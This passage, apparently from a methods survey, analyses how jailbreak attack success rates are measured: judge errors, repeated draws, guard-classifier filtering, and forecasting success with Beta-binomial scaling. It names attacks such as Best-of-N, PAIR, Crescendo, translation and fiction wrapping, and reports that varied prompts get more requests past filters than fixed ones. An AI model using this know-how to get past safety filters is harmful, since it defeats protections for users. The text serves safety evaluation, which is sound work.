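Keyword matching had found no successes with one response per request. A low success rate on every request is enough to explain the jump, as it was for the model judge. Some of the responses were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

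The same work includes an example of a judging error that repeats. For an attack that translates requests into less common languages, keyword matching counted 144 of 150 attempts as successes (50 requests on each of three models), while the model judge counted 4. When Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from one of the models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. A keyword judge will count such a response as a success every time, so repeating the test would only make the result look more reliable.

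On an attack that wraps requests in fiction, the classifier counted 0 successes in 150, while the model judge counted 56. Nguyen and colleagues caution that disagreement doesn't show which judge is wrong. Still, whether an attack appears never to succeed can depend on the judge. The classifier counted more successes than the model judge on translations and fewer on fiction, so no single adjustment for strictness would reconcile them.

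### Requiring every verdict to agree

A tester who worries that a single success was luck can require several. Monteuuis and colleagues count a prompt as a success only if all k verdicts on it are "harmful". If each verdict is on a new, independently sampled response and the judge makes no mistakes, a prompt with success rate θ passes with probability θ^k, so the share of prompts that pass estimates E[θ^k].

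This measure picks out the reliable successes. With k = 10, a request with θ = 0.5 passes about once in a thousand tries, one with θ = 0.9 passes 35% of the time, and only requests very close to 1 pass dependably. ASR@N does the reverse and brings out the rare successes. Together they separate the three models from the worked example, which all score 20% on one draw:

| Ten draws per request | Model A (all θ = 0.2) | Model B (20 always, 80 never) | Model C (Beta) |
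| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one success | 89% | 20% | 46% |
| All ten succeed | about 0% | 20% | 3% |

As k grows, E[θ^k] falls toward the share of requests with θ exactly 1. Judge errors distort this measure too, but through misses rather than false alarms. If the judge misses 5% of harmful responses, a request that always succeeds will be marked successful on all ten attempts only 60% of the time.

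Monteuuis and colleagues tested four attacks: Best-of-N, two in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt (PAIR and TAP), and one that works up to the request over several turns (Crescendo). They ran the attacks on five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and used two sizes of Meta's Llama Guard 3 as judges. In all 11 combinations, the success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points as k went from 1 to 10. PAIR's rate, for instance, fell from 96% to 80%.

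With the judge at temperature 0, every curve was flat from k = 1 to k = 10. Crescendo's rate at k = 10 fell from 86% with the judge at temperature 0 to 32% with the judge at temperature 1.

Exactly flat curves in every combination almost certainly mean that the ten verdicts concerned the same saved response. If the target had written a new response for each verdict, at least some prompts should have failed on some draws, even with a perfectly consistent judge. The drop of 12 to 24 points therefore measures how often Llama Guard gives different verdicts on the same response, and E[θ^k] for the target remains unknown. The drop also does not show that the lost successes were false, since a noisy judge sometimes fails to flag plainly harmful responses.

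The prompt set was also small. According to the main text, it had 10 prompts, each attacked with five random seeds, so one changed verdict moves the rate for that seed by 10 points. (The number of prompts is 1,000 in an appendix, but nearly all the reported rates are multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 attacks.) Even if the 50 attacks were independent, a rate of 80% would have a 95% interval from about 67% to 89%. The fall with k appeared in every combination, so its direction is believable, but its size is only roughly known.

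### Repeating the judge or repeating the target

Two requests can both have an observed attack success rate of 50% for different reasons. On the first, half of the responses are clearly harmful and half are clear refusals. On the second, every response is borderline and the judge flags each one half the time. If the tester generates a new response for every verdict, the two requests look identical. If the tester collects ten verdicts on one saved response, the first request gets ten matching verdicts and looks like an "always" or a "never", depending on which response was saved. The second gets about five of each verdict.

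Separating the model's variation from the judge's takes several responses per request and several verdicts per response. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which contains no jailbreaks, collected three responses per request and graded each one three times. For every model, responses varied about 1.6 to 3.1 times as much as gradings of the same response, so the paper recommends spending the budget on new responses. That ratio may not hold for jailbreaks, where a refusing model may vary very little and a judge may vary a lot on borderline text.

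### Two judges and one human reader

Biroli had two model judges score the same 12 million responses from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Granite Guardian, from IBM, flagged 4.4% as harmful, and the classifier that comes with HarmBench flagged 0.3%. Biroli then labelled 500 responses by hand without seeing the verdicts, taking them from a second run of four million (10,000 altered versions of each of 400 requests, with one response to each version). Leaving out 37 unclear cases, the results were:

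| Verdicts | Responses in the run | Harmful, of those labelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both judges flag | 5,092 | 84 of 96 |
| Only Granite flags, 20 hardest requests | 2,893 | 2 of 97 |
| Only Granite flags, other requests | 166,159 | 11 of 90 |
| Only HarmBench flags | 6,118 | 61 of 84 |
| Neither flags | 3,819,738 | 3 of 96 |

Weighted by group size, 14% of Granite's flags and 79% of HarmBench's were correct according to the human labels. But both judges missed many harmful responses. In the last row, 3 of the 96 labelled responses were harmful, and because that group is so large, this implies about 119,000 harmful responses that neither judge caught, four times as many as in all the flagged groups together. The true rate would then be about 3.7%, close to Granite's 4.4% and more than ten times HarmBench's figure. Granite's average is roughly right because its false alarms happen to offset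 the harmful responses it misses.

The estimate depends heavily on those three responses. Their share has a 95% interval from 1% to 9%, which puts the true rate anywhere from about 2% to 9%. Biroli also counted partial or degraded answers as harmful, and a stricter reader might have found none. But even at the low end of the interval, Granite misses over 60% of harmful responses and HarmBench misses well over 80%.

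The choice of judge also affects how many requests look unbreakable. After 10,000 draws per request, the number of requests with no successes was 0 out of 400 with Granite as the judge, 5 with HarmBench, and 39 if both judges had to agree. On the 20 hardest requests, Granite flagged about 1.4% of responses as successes, nearly all of them falsely. At that rate, a request that never succeeds would get about 140 false successes in 10,000 draws. Biroli fitted a single false alarm rate to all requests and got about 0.3%. Correcting every request by that rate would have left most of the false successes on these 20 in place.

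### What to check before calling a request "always" or "never"

If a request succeeds on all ten of its draws, the first thing to check is whether those were ten new responses or ten verdicts on the same response. Even if they were new responses, ten out of ten is consistent with a θ as low as 0.74 (the lower 95% limit), so the group should be called "usually" unless there are many more draws.

Someone also has to read at least five of the flagged responses, chosen at random. Five are enough to catch most of the judge's repeated errors, because if no more than half of the flagged responses were truly harmful, all five would be harmful at most about 3% of the time. A second model judge is a poor substitute because judges often make the same mistakes.

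When the judge finds no successes for a request, its misses need checking. With a perfect judge, 100 draws without a success rule out a θ above 3% at 95% confidence. If the judge misses half of the harmful responses, that limit doubles to 6%, and at the 83% miss rate that the audit implies for Granite, it rises to about 18%. Estimating the miss rate requires reading unflagged responses, which is tedious because most are refusals, so it makes sense to start with those that don't open with one.

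Some unflagged responses aren't refusals. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) point out that a missing final answer shouldn't count as a successful refusal. They also note that a model can give harmful help in its visible reasoning and then refuse in its answer. A judge that reads only the answer would put such a request in the "never" group.

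If a request has only one or two recorded successes in 100 draws, someone should read every flagged response before deciding that the request can be broken. A judge with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about that many responses even if the request never succeeded.

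## A filter that let 10 requests through every time and 86 never

A guard classifier is a separate model that screens each prompt and either blocks it or passes it to the target. The system records each decision, so a tester can count how often a request got past the filter without a judge rating any responses.

In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted these outcomes for 100 HarmBench requests, with 100 draws each. The filter was Llama Guard 3, and the target behind it was Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1. When the filter blocked a prompt, the system returned a standard refusal without passing the prompt to the target.

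The researchers compared two attacks. For each request, one sent a single fixed prompt 100 times, and the other sent 100 varied prompts once each.

| 10,000 draws per attack | One fixed prompt per request | A hundred varied prompts per request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draws that passed the filter | 1,315 (13.2%) | 258 (2.6%) |
| Requests that passed at least once | 14 | 53 |
| Draws with harmful output | 513 (5.1%) | 23 (0.2%) |
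| Requests with harmful output at least once | 13 | 16 |

With the fixed prompts, 10 requests passed on all 100 draws, 86 passed on none, and 4 passed on some. With the varied prompts, 53 requests passed at least once, most often just once and at most 41 times. A single fixed prompt was five times as likely to pass as a single varied one, but over 100 draws the varied prompts got nearly four times as many requests past the filter at least once.

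### The same prompt gets the same verdict

Llama Guard 3 labels a prompt from its text alone. The same text nearly always gets the same label, so a fixed prompt's chance of passing is close to either 0 or 1, and resending it barely raises the chance that it gets through. With one draw per request, the filter would have let through about 13 of the fixed prompts, and the other 99 draws raised that to 14.

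If each draw had passed independently with probability 13.2%, every request would have passed about 13 times and practically none would have been blocked every time. The four requests in between passed on 315 of their 400 draws. They were probably near-ties, where a little randomness in the classifier's output can change the label.

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this consistency directly on another task, detecting phishing. Llama Guard 3 classified 200 emails three times each, and none of the 400 repeat verdicts differed from the first. Five general-purpose language models changed between 1.5% and 5.2% of their verdicts on the same emails, and between 4.8% and 8.6% when screening requests to an assistant. The Llama Guard 3 result fits the explanation, although it comes from emails rather than jailbreak prompts.

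Each varied prompt is a new text, so the filter judges it afresh. With a 2.6% chance per attempt, a hundred independent attempts would get a request through 93% of the time. The actual figure was 53%, so some requests were also harder than others under the varied prompts.

A tester who used only the fixed prompts would have seen an almost perfect all-or-nothing split, but that split depends on the exact wording of those 100 prompts. Of the 53 requests that passed with a varied prompt, at most 14 had already passed with the fixed one. So at least 39 of the 86 requests that never passed with the fixed prompt did pass with a varied one.

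However, changing a prompt's text doesn't always make it a new attempt. Zhang and colleagues also tried a second way of generating a hundred varied prompts per request. It got 86 requests past Llama Guard 3, compared with 53 for the first method. Against WildGuard, another guard classifier, the second method got 67 requests through and the first got 93. The typical request had 100 distinct prompts under both methods. The changes have to affect something that the particular classifier responds to, and counting distinct texts can't show whether they do.

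For the same reason, a filter's block rate depends on the attack as well as the filter. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found that a guard model cut one attack's success rate on Vicuna 7B, a small open-weight model, from 74% to 3%. A different kind of attack, with one thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded 19% of the time against the same guard.

### What came out of the target

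A prompt that passes the filter still has to get a harmful response from the target. For an exact prompt, the success rate of the whole system is therefore a product:

θ = (chance of passing the filter) × (chance of harmful output once it has passed).

With a fixed prompt, the first factor is close to 0 or 1, but the second can be anything in between, so the filter's clean split doesn't have to appear in the final output. This happened with WildGuard, which Zhang and colleagues ran behind a text-cleaning step that made little difference when tested alone. Of the fixed prompts, 60 got through and 60.0% of draws passed, so those 60 must have passed practically every time. Yet only one request produced harmful output on 95 or more of its 100 draws. Another 57 did so on some draws, typically around 39, and 42 never did.

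With Llama Guard 3, the two attacks produced harmful output for similar numbers of requests at this stage, because requests that passed the filter with a fixed prompt got many more attempts at the target. They usually got all 100, and 39% of those attempts led to harmful output, so 13 of the 14 requests produced some. With varied prompts, 53 requests passed, but only 16 produced harmful output. They got only about five attempts each on average, and often just one, and 9% of those attempts succeeded.

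The difference between 13 and 16 could easily be due to chance. Both attacks used the same requests, so Zhang and colleagues could compare them request by request with McNemar's test, which looks only at the requests where the attacks had different outcomes. Both attacks succeeded on 6 requests and neither did on 77. Of the remaining 17, 10 produced harmful output only with the varied prompts and 7 only with the fixed prompt. If the attacks were equally good, those 17 requests would be like tosses of a fair coin, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 7 would happen 63% of the time (p = 0.63). The split would have had to be at least 13 to 4 for p to fall below the usual 5% threshold.

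The test doesn't show that the attacks are equally good either. The varied prompts produced only 23 harmful responses across 16 requests, so at least 9 of those requests had exactly one. In a rerun, the count of 16 could easily rise or fall by several.

The difference at the filter, 53 requests against 14, is far too large to be chance. Even if no request passed under both attacks, which is the least favorable case, the same test would give a p-value below 0.0001.

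### Other targets behind the same filters

A filter that reads only the prompt should give the same results whichever model is behind it. Zhang and colleagues checked this by repeating the experiment with two more target models and both filters. The harmful-output counts for Qwen and Gemma below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Filter and target | Passed, fixed prompt | Passed, varied prompts | Harmful output, fixed prompt | Harmful output, varied prompts |
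| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3, Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 53 | 13 | 16 |
| Llama Guard 3, Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 | 53 | 14 | 13 |
| Llama Guard 3, Gemma 2 9B | 14 | 53 | 14 | 11 |
| WildGuard, Llama 3.1 8B | 60 | 93 | 58 | 78 |
| WildGuard, Qwen 2.5 7B | 60 | 93 | 58 | 63 |
| WildGuard, Gemma 2 9B | 60 | 93 | 59 | 34 |

The filter columns hardly change from target to target, so a tester can measure a filter once and reuse the result, with no target and no judge. The output columns change a lot. The varied prompts are ahead in three rows and the fixed prompts in the other three. (Zhang and colleagues count four rows for the varied prompts, because they divide each figure by what the same attack achieves with no defense, and the varied prompts were much weaker against an undefended Gemma.)

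Varying the prompt can still make a large difference to the final output, provided that the prompts that get past the filter also work on the target. The main comparison can't isolate this effect, because the two attacks differ in the kind of prompt as well as in whether it varies. A further run on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Guard 3 isolated it by keeping the format of the fixed prompts and rewording only the request inside them on every draw. The number of requests with harmful output rose from 13 to 57, an increase of 44 (95% interval 34 to 54).

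### Stopping 99.8% of draws and losing 12 requests

Zhang and colleagues also compared Llama Guard 3 with a defense of a different type, called SAGE, which has no separate filter. SAGE adds an instruction to each prompt that tells the target to check the request for harm before answering. Both defenses protected Gemma 2 9B against fixed prompts, again with 100 requests and 100 draws each:

| | SAGE | Llama Guard 3 |
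| --- | --- | --- |
| Draws without harmful output | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| Draws with harmful output | 23 | 444 |
| Requests with harmful output at least once | 12 | 10 |
| Harmful draws per affected request | about 2 | about 44 |

(The last experiment had 14 affected requests for Llama Guard 3 on Gemma. The researchers had corrected an error in the fixed prompts in between, so the two figures come from slightly different attacks.)

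The filter's average attack success rate is about 19 times SAGE's, but a persistent attacker succeeds on about the same number of requests against either defense. All the harmful draws behind the filter came from 10 requests, which failed nearly half the time, while SAGE's few harmful draws were spread over 12. The upper bound from the worked example, 1 − (1 − ASR@1)^100, gives 21 requests for SAGE and 99 for the filter, so SAGE's count is more than half of its bound and the filter's is about a tenth.

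The "stopping" rates count every draw without harmful output, whatever the reason. Llama Guard 3 itself blocked 92.5% of draws, and the other three percentage points of its rate came from prompts that it let through but that produced nothing harmful from Gemma. SAGE blocks nothing itself, so its 99.8% consists entirely of Gemma's refusals and other harmless responses.

The gap of two requests is too small to rank the defenses, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. When they reran an earlier test of SAGE on Gemma with a new random seed and different hardware, the number of affected requests fell from 15 to 8, while the average barely changed (0.22% to 0.20%). With about 20 harmful draws in 10,000, chance largely determines whether they come from 8 requests or 15.

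Judge errors could also account for many of these few successes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in a thousand would produce about 10 of the 23. In the earlier test, a second grading of SAGE's 22 harmful responses found that 5 had no real substance and only 3 contained usable specifics, all on the same request. The comparison is good evidence that a much better average doesn't necessarily mean fewer lost requests, but the count of 12 is uncertain.

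Temperature also made a large difference. At temperature 0, SAGE lost no requests and the filter lost 9. SAGE produces its safety check and its answer in the same generation, so at temperature 1 each new draw gives the check another chance to fail. The filter uses a separate model, so the target's temperature doesn't affect its decisions. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend screening prompts in a separate, deterministic step, but they didn't measure how much delay this would add or how many harmless requests it would refuse.

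### A hundred draws that were one attempt

Zhang and colleagues found a serious flaw in their pipeline for the first version of the experiment. The target ran at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. This did no harm when the prompts varied, since each draw had a new text. But with a fixed prompt, nothing changed between draws apart from tiny rounding differences on the server, so the hundred draws were repeats of a single attempt.

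Nobody could have spotted this by reading the responses, because each was a real response from the model. The researchers noticed it only while preparing a larger run, when they counted the distinct prompts per request and found one instead of the hundred they expected. They then checked all 95 sets of the project's stored results and found the flaw in 6 of the 18 sets from that round and in the corresponding sets from three earlier rounds. All the affected sets used fixed prompts.

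The average success rates from those runs were still valid for a single greedy response, but the share of requests with at least one success in 100 draws was not valid, because an attacker who made 100 attempts at temperature 1 would get 100 different responses. The researchers raised the temperature to 1 for both attacks and reran everything.

How many attempts 100 draws amount to depends on which part of the system is under test:

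| 100 draws on one request | Attempts at the filter | Attempts at the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed prompt, temperature 0 | 1 | 1 if the prompt passes, otherwise none |
| Fixed prompt, temperature 1 | 1 | 100 if the prompt passes, otherwise none |
| A hundred varied prompts | up to 100 | one for each prompt that passes |

The middle row is the repaired experiment. Even there, because the attack uses fixed prompts, it tests the filter only about once per request. This isn't a flaw, but it means the 10,000 filter verdicts are not 10,000 independent observations. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) warns that on ordinary benchmarks, too, counting repeats of a question as independent runs makes p-values unreliable, and that reruns at temperature 0 are the extreme case.

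### Counting distinct responses

Zhang and colleagues propose a check that divides the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of draws, then takes the median over all requests. With 100 draws, the ratio for a request ranges from 0.01 if all the responses are identical to 1 if they are all different. After the repair, the median was between 0.97 and 1.00 in the main sets of results.

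A low value is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that something is wrong. An effective filter produces many identical responses because it returns the same standard refusal every time it blocks a prompt. Llama Guard 3 blocked 86 of the 100 fixed prompts every time, which puts the median at 0.01. The median for the varied prompts would be only 0.02, even though the filter checked a hundred different texts for each request. The median request there passed about once, giving one standard refusal and one response from the target. A target that refuses everything in nearly the same words can also lower the value.

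A high value doesn't prove that the attempts were separate either. In an experiment reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines sent one harmless prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct responses. The differences came from the batching and rounding effects described earlier. But all 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. If a model refuses within its first few words, differences that start at the 103rd token won't turn the refusal into compliance, however many distinct texts they produce.

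This matters for the failures that Broadwater found at temperature 0. Broadwater reports exactly 100 "unique samples" for every prompt at every temperature and concludes that the responses genuinely vary. If "unique samples" means separate records, they could still be a single attempt repeated 100 times. If it means different texts, small differences in wording late in the response would be enough to produce them.

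When the system includes a filter, two measures are more useful than one ratio. The number of distinct prompts per request limits how many attempts the filter can have faced. The ratio of distinct responses to draws, calculated only on draws that passed the filter, shows whether the target was generating a new answer each time. Standard refusals can't lower this ratio. If it is high but the temperature was 0, the tester should compare how the responses begin, because responses that differ only near the end still count as distinct.

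## Fitting one Beta distribution to twelve jailbreak tests

Few testers can make thousands of draws on every request, so they make fewer and extrapolate. Extrapolating requires knowing how ASR@N grows with N, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that growth puzzling.

For a single request, the chance that every draw fails falls exponentially with the number of draws. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, 90 independent draws on a request with θ = 0.01 all fail with probability 40%, and each further 90 draws multiply that probability by 0.4.

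The average over a test set falls much more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed the data of Hughes and colleagues on 159 HarmBench requests and found that most models follow

−log(ASR@N) ≈ a × N^(−b).

When ASR@N is close to 1, the left side is almost equal to the unbroken share, 1 − ASR@N. The curve is a power law, so ten times as many draws always multiply the left side by 10^(−b). For text attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, b was 0.31, so ten times as many draws only about halved the left side. The exponents for the six models that followed the law ranged from 0.26 to 0.49. Yet when Schaeffer and colleagues plotted each request separately, every curve was exponential.

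### Where the power law comes from

Their theorem traces the slow decline to the requests with very small θ. Suppose that near zero the density of θ across requests is close to C × θ^(b−1), for some positive constants C and b. Then for large N,

−log(ASR@N) ≈ C × Γ(b) × N^(−b).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions (for a whole number m, Γ(m) = (m − 1)!). A second theorem proves the converse, that under mild conditions a power law with exponent b arises only if the density behaves like θ^(b−1) near zero.

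The proof idea is short. When N is large, (1 − θ)^N is practically zero unless θ is tiny, and for tiny θ it is very close to e^(−Nθ). The unbroken share therefore depends only on the density near zero:

1 − ASR@N ≈ ∫ C θ^(b−1) e^(−Nθ) dθ.

Substituting u = Nθ takes a factor of N^(−b) outside the integral and leaves ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du, which is Γ(b) by definition.

The share of requests still unbroken after N draws is roughly the share with θ below 1/N, because most requests with θ well above 1/N have been broken by then and most with θ well below it have not. For b between 0 and 1, the two shares differ by at most about 12%. Taking ten times as many draws lowers the cutoff tenfold, and b determines how many requests still lie below it.

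If all requests have the same θ, or if none has a θ below some positive minimum, the average falls exponentially too, rather than as a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues give this explanation for the one exception in their jailbreak data, Meta's Llama 3 8B. Every request to that model broke within the budget, and the share still unbroken fell faster than any power law. The same must eventually happen in any finite test set in which every θ is above zero, because even the hardest request's chance of staying unbroken falls exponentially with more attempts. The power law describes only the earlier part of the decline.

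A Beta distribution has a density proportional to θ^(α−1) near zero, so its exponent b is α. Other families with the same behavior near zero give the same exponent, so a power law in the results is not evidence for a Beta distribution in particular.

### From success counts to a forecast

Feng and colleagues turned this relationship into a forecasting method called SABER (scaling-aware best-of-N estimation of risk). It has four steps.

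First, the tester makes n draws on each request and writes down k, the number of successes.

The second step is to assume a model for those counts. Each request's θ comes from a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, and draws on the same request are independent. For a known θ, the count k would follow a binomial distribution. Averaging over the possible values of θ gives the beta-binomial distribution,

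Pr(k successes in n draws) = (n choose k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β),

where B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y).

Third, a computer searches for the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. This is a maximum likelihood fit.

Fourth, the fitted values go into the scaling formula

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

which is the theorem with the Beta distribution's own constant in place of C.

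Feng and colleagues usually got better forecasts from a variant that starts from a measured value. The tester already knows ASR@n, the share of requests broken within the n draws, so the formula only has to describe the growth from n to N:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

The constant cancels, so β no longer matters. For example, one attack on GPT-4.1-mini broke about 63% of the requests within 100 draws, and the fit gave α = 0.16. Going from 100 to 1,000 draws multiplies the unbroken share by (1/10)^0.16, or 0.69. The unbroken share therefore falls from 37% to 25%, which means a forecast of 75% broken, and the actual figure was 75.2%.

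### Why the fit should use counts

Fitting a Beta distribution directly to the requests' observed success rates, k/n, goes wrong for two reasons.

The first difficulty is how to handle requests with no successes. A request with no successes in ten draws has an observed rate of 0, and the Beta likelihood involves the logarithm of that rate, which is minus infinity. The tester has to drop the zeros or replace them with a small number, and either choice changes α, the parameter that controls the forecast. The beta-binomial formula avoids this problem because it uses counts, and a count of k = 0 has an ordinary probability.

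The second reason is sampling noise, which also distorts histograms of observed success rates. It adds E[θ(1 − θ)]/n to the variance of the proportions. In model A, where θ = 0.2 for every request, the proportions from ten draws per request still have a variance of 0.016. A Beta distribution with mean 0.2 and that variance has parameters 1.8 and 7.2, which wrongly implies that requests differ. It predicts an ASR@10 of 78%, but the correct value is 89%. The beta-binomial formula already accounts for sampling noise, so fitting it to the counts would find little or no variation between requests.

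Counts also show how precisely each proportion is estimated. A request with 2 successes in 4 draws has the same proportion as one with 200 in 400, but the second is much stronger evidence that θ is near 0.5. The likelihood automatically gives the second more weight, which is useful when some requests have more draws than others.

### Predicting 1,000 draws from 100

Feng and colleagues tested the method on the same 159 HarmBench requests, using all twelve combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. Two of the attacks were already compared on GPT-4.1-mini: the random text changes of Hughes and colleagues, and ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial additions. The third, Jailbreak-R1, is a reasoning model trained to rewrite the request using various strategies. The targets were GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, both at temperature 1, and the judges were the HarmBench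 classifier and GPT-4.1-mini with written instructions.

For each combination, the researchers made 10,000 draws per request, or 1.59 million in total, to measure the true ASR@N for N up to 1,000. They then forecast ASR@1000 using only 100 of those draws per request, chosen at random, and repeated this five times.

| Attack and target | Judge | α | β | True ASR@1000 | Forecast | Fit test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
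| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench | 0.16 | 0.44 | 75.2% | 74.3% | pass |
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.15 | 0.50 | 72.2% | 70.0% | pass |
| ADV-LLM, Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 1.44 | 0.67 | 100.0% | 100.0% | pass |
| ADV-LLM, Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1-mini | 1.01 | 0.77 | 99.3% | 99.8% | fail |
| Random changes, GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench | 0.37 | 2.14 | 92.6% | 89.4% | pass |
| Random changes, GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.31 | 2.10 | 88.6% | 82.5% | marginal |
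| Random changes, Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 0.81 | 14.31 | 97.6% | 96.4% | pass |
| Random changes, Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.54 | 16.16 | 88.0% | 88.9% | pass |
| Jailbreak-R1, GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench | 0.99 | 3.94 | 100.0% | 99.7% | pass |
| Jailbreak-R1, GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.72 | 4.04 | 98.4% | 97.9% | pass |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 0.64 | 5.55 | 98.7% | 96.4% | fail |
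| Jailbreak-R1, Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.51 | 7.76 | 92.7% | 90.6% | pass |

The forecasts missed by an average of 1.66 percentage points across the rows of the paper's table, though the introduction gives 1.25. The naive estimate used for comparison missed by 12.04 points.

The naive estimate is a weak baseline. It takes each request's observed proportion as the true θ and computes 1 − (1 − θ)^1000, which predicts a chance of practically 100% for any request with at least one success in 100 draws and 0 for the rest. The naive forecast of ASR@1000 is therefore just the measured ASR@100, and its average error of 12 points is how much coverage grew between 100 and 1,000 draws. SABER predicts most of that growth, which is a real achievement, though a smaller one than "86% less error" suggests.

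Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low and two were too high. The largest miss, 6 points, was an underestimate. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate and leave it for future work. In a safety forecast, underestimating is worse than overestimating, because a developer who relied on the number would expect slightly more protection than the model has.

Shorter forecasts can work with much smaller samples. With ten draws per request, the method estimated the ASR@50 of Jailbreak-R1 on GPT-4.1-mini at 93.05%. The true value was 93.3%, and the naive estimate was 70.6%. All of these tests extrapolate by a factor of ten or less, and they don't show how well the method works on requests outside HarmBench. Feng and colleagues also note that the fitted α and β apply only to one combination of attack, target, judge and test set. For the random changes on Llama 3.1 8B, switching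 only the judge lowered α from 0.81 to 0.54 and raised the share of requests still unbroken after 1,000 draws from 2% to 12%.

### Reading the twelve shapes

Only the first two fits in the table, both for ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini, are U-shaped, with both parameters below 1. The fit with parameters 0.16 and 0.44 puts about 55% of requests at a θ below 0.1, about 11% above 0.9, and a third in between. Of the twelve fits, this one is closest to model B, in which each request either always or never succeeds, but it is still not very close.

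Eight of the twelve fitted curves are highest at zero and fall steadily toward one. In these tests, most requests have low success rates, some have moderate ones, and almost none succeed every time. With the random changes on GPT-4.1-mini, 58% of requests have a θ below 0.1 under the fitted curve, and about 0.2% have a θ above 0.9.

The remaining two fits, for ADV-LLM on Llama 3.1 8B, rise toward 1. The attack usually succeeds on the first attempt, and there is no group of requests on which it keeps failing. ADV-LLM was trained against Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, using HarmBench requests, which probably explains much of its success.

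A typical result in this experiment has one peak, at zero, and a tail. Feng and colleagues describe α below 1 and β below 2 as the common range, but in their own table only the two U-shaped fits satisfy both conditions. This matters because they guarantee that the scaling formula is accurate at 20 or more draws only within that range. For a β as large as 16, the formula is off by about 3 points at 100 draws. The paper also gives a corrected version that removes nearly all of that error by replacing N with N + β + (α − 1)/2.

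Feng and colleagues checked whether a Beta distribution describes the counts by comparing them with each fit's predictions, using two tests and a combined p-value. Nine of the twelve fits pass at the 5% level. Of the other three, one is marginal, with a p-value of 0.032, and two have p-values below 0.01. They attribute the three failures to borderline p-values or to too many requests with observed success rates near 0 or 1. Citing borderline p-values only restates the result, but too many rates near 0 or 1 would mean that the real distribution has sharper peaks at the ends than any single Beta curve can match.

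Failing the fit test did little harm to the forecasts, with errors of 0.5 and 2.3 points for the two clear failures. The anchored formula requires a good fit only near zero, whereas the test also penalizes misfits in the middle and at the top.

Passing doesn't prove much either. Under the first fit in the table, about 26% of requests have a θ below 0.001. These requests will almost always show no successes in 100 draws, just like requests that can never succeed. Replacing them all with requests at θ = 0 would hardly change the counts, but it would cap ASR@N. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same method to their own jailbreak data, a single Beta could not represent the results. The next section covers alternatives.

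### How the weaker attack took the lead

The fitted curves explain why the random changes overtake ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini. These are the two attacks under the HarmBench judge:

| | ADV-LLM (0.16, 0.44) | Random changes (0.37, 2.14) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASR@1, from the fit | 27% | 15% |
| ASR@15, from the fit | 52% | 56% |
| ASR@100, from the fit | 65% | 77% |
| ASR@1000, from the fit | 76% | 90% |
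| ASR@1000, measured | 75% | 93% |
| Requests with θ above 0.9, from the fit | 11% | 0.2% |
| Requests with θ below 0.001, from the fit | 26% | 11% |

ADV-LLM has the U-shaped fit. Its early lead comes largely from requests on which it nearly always succeeds, where further attempts can't add anything. Compared with the random changes, it also has many more requests on which it almost never succeeds. The random changes rarely succeed on the first attempt, but they have at least a small chance on most requests, and that chance grows large over repeated attempts. The fitted curves cross at about nine attempts. In the measured results, the random changes were ahead by the fifteenth.

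A small α therefore means that risk grows slowly with more draws. Taking ten times as many draws multiplies the unbroken share by 0.69 when α is 0.16, by 0.43 when it is 0.37, and by 0.1 when it is 1. One sentence in the paper associates a small α with rapidly growing risk, but the paper's formulas and results are all consistent with slow growth.

The formula also works backwards. To find how many draws it takes to break a share τ of the requests, the tester solves for N:

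N ≈ n × [(1 − ASR@n)/(1 − τ)]^(1/α).

Feng and colleagues tried this for τ = 95% on three combinations, starting from 200 draws per request. They predicted 466, 382 and 197 draws, and the true values were 484, 320 and 223. The errors, which reach 19%, are larger than those for ASR@N because the exponent 1/α magnifies any mistake.

All three of those cases have an α of at least 0.64, but ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini has an α of 0.16, which puts the exponent above 6. Starting from the measured 75% at 1,000 draws, the formula gives about 22 million draws per request to reach 95%. Even if a tester knew all 159 success rates exactly, α would have a standard error of about 0.014, and moving α by one standard error changes the estimate to 10 million or 59 million draws. That range also assumes that the Beta curve holds for requests with success rates of one in a million, which nobody has measured.

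### How many draws a fit needs

Tian and colleagues showed that with n draws per request, the distribution of the counts depends only on the first n moments of θ. A Beta distribution has two parameters, so two draws per request are enough in principle to determine it, but the shape of the curve then comes from the Beta assumption rather than from the data.

The first test set below is the earlier one that two draws per request could not distinguish from model C. They could not distinguish the second from model C either:

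| Out of 100 requests | A third with θ = 0.6, the rest with θ = 0 | A ninth with θ = 1, the rest with θ = 0.1 |
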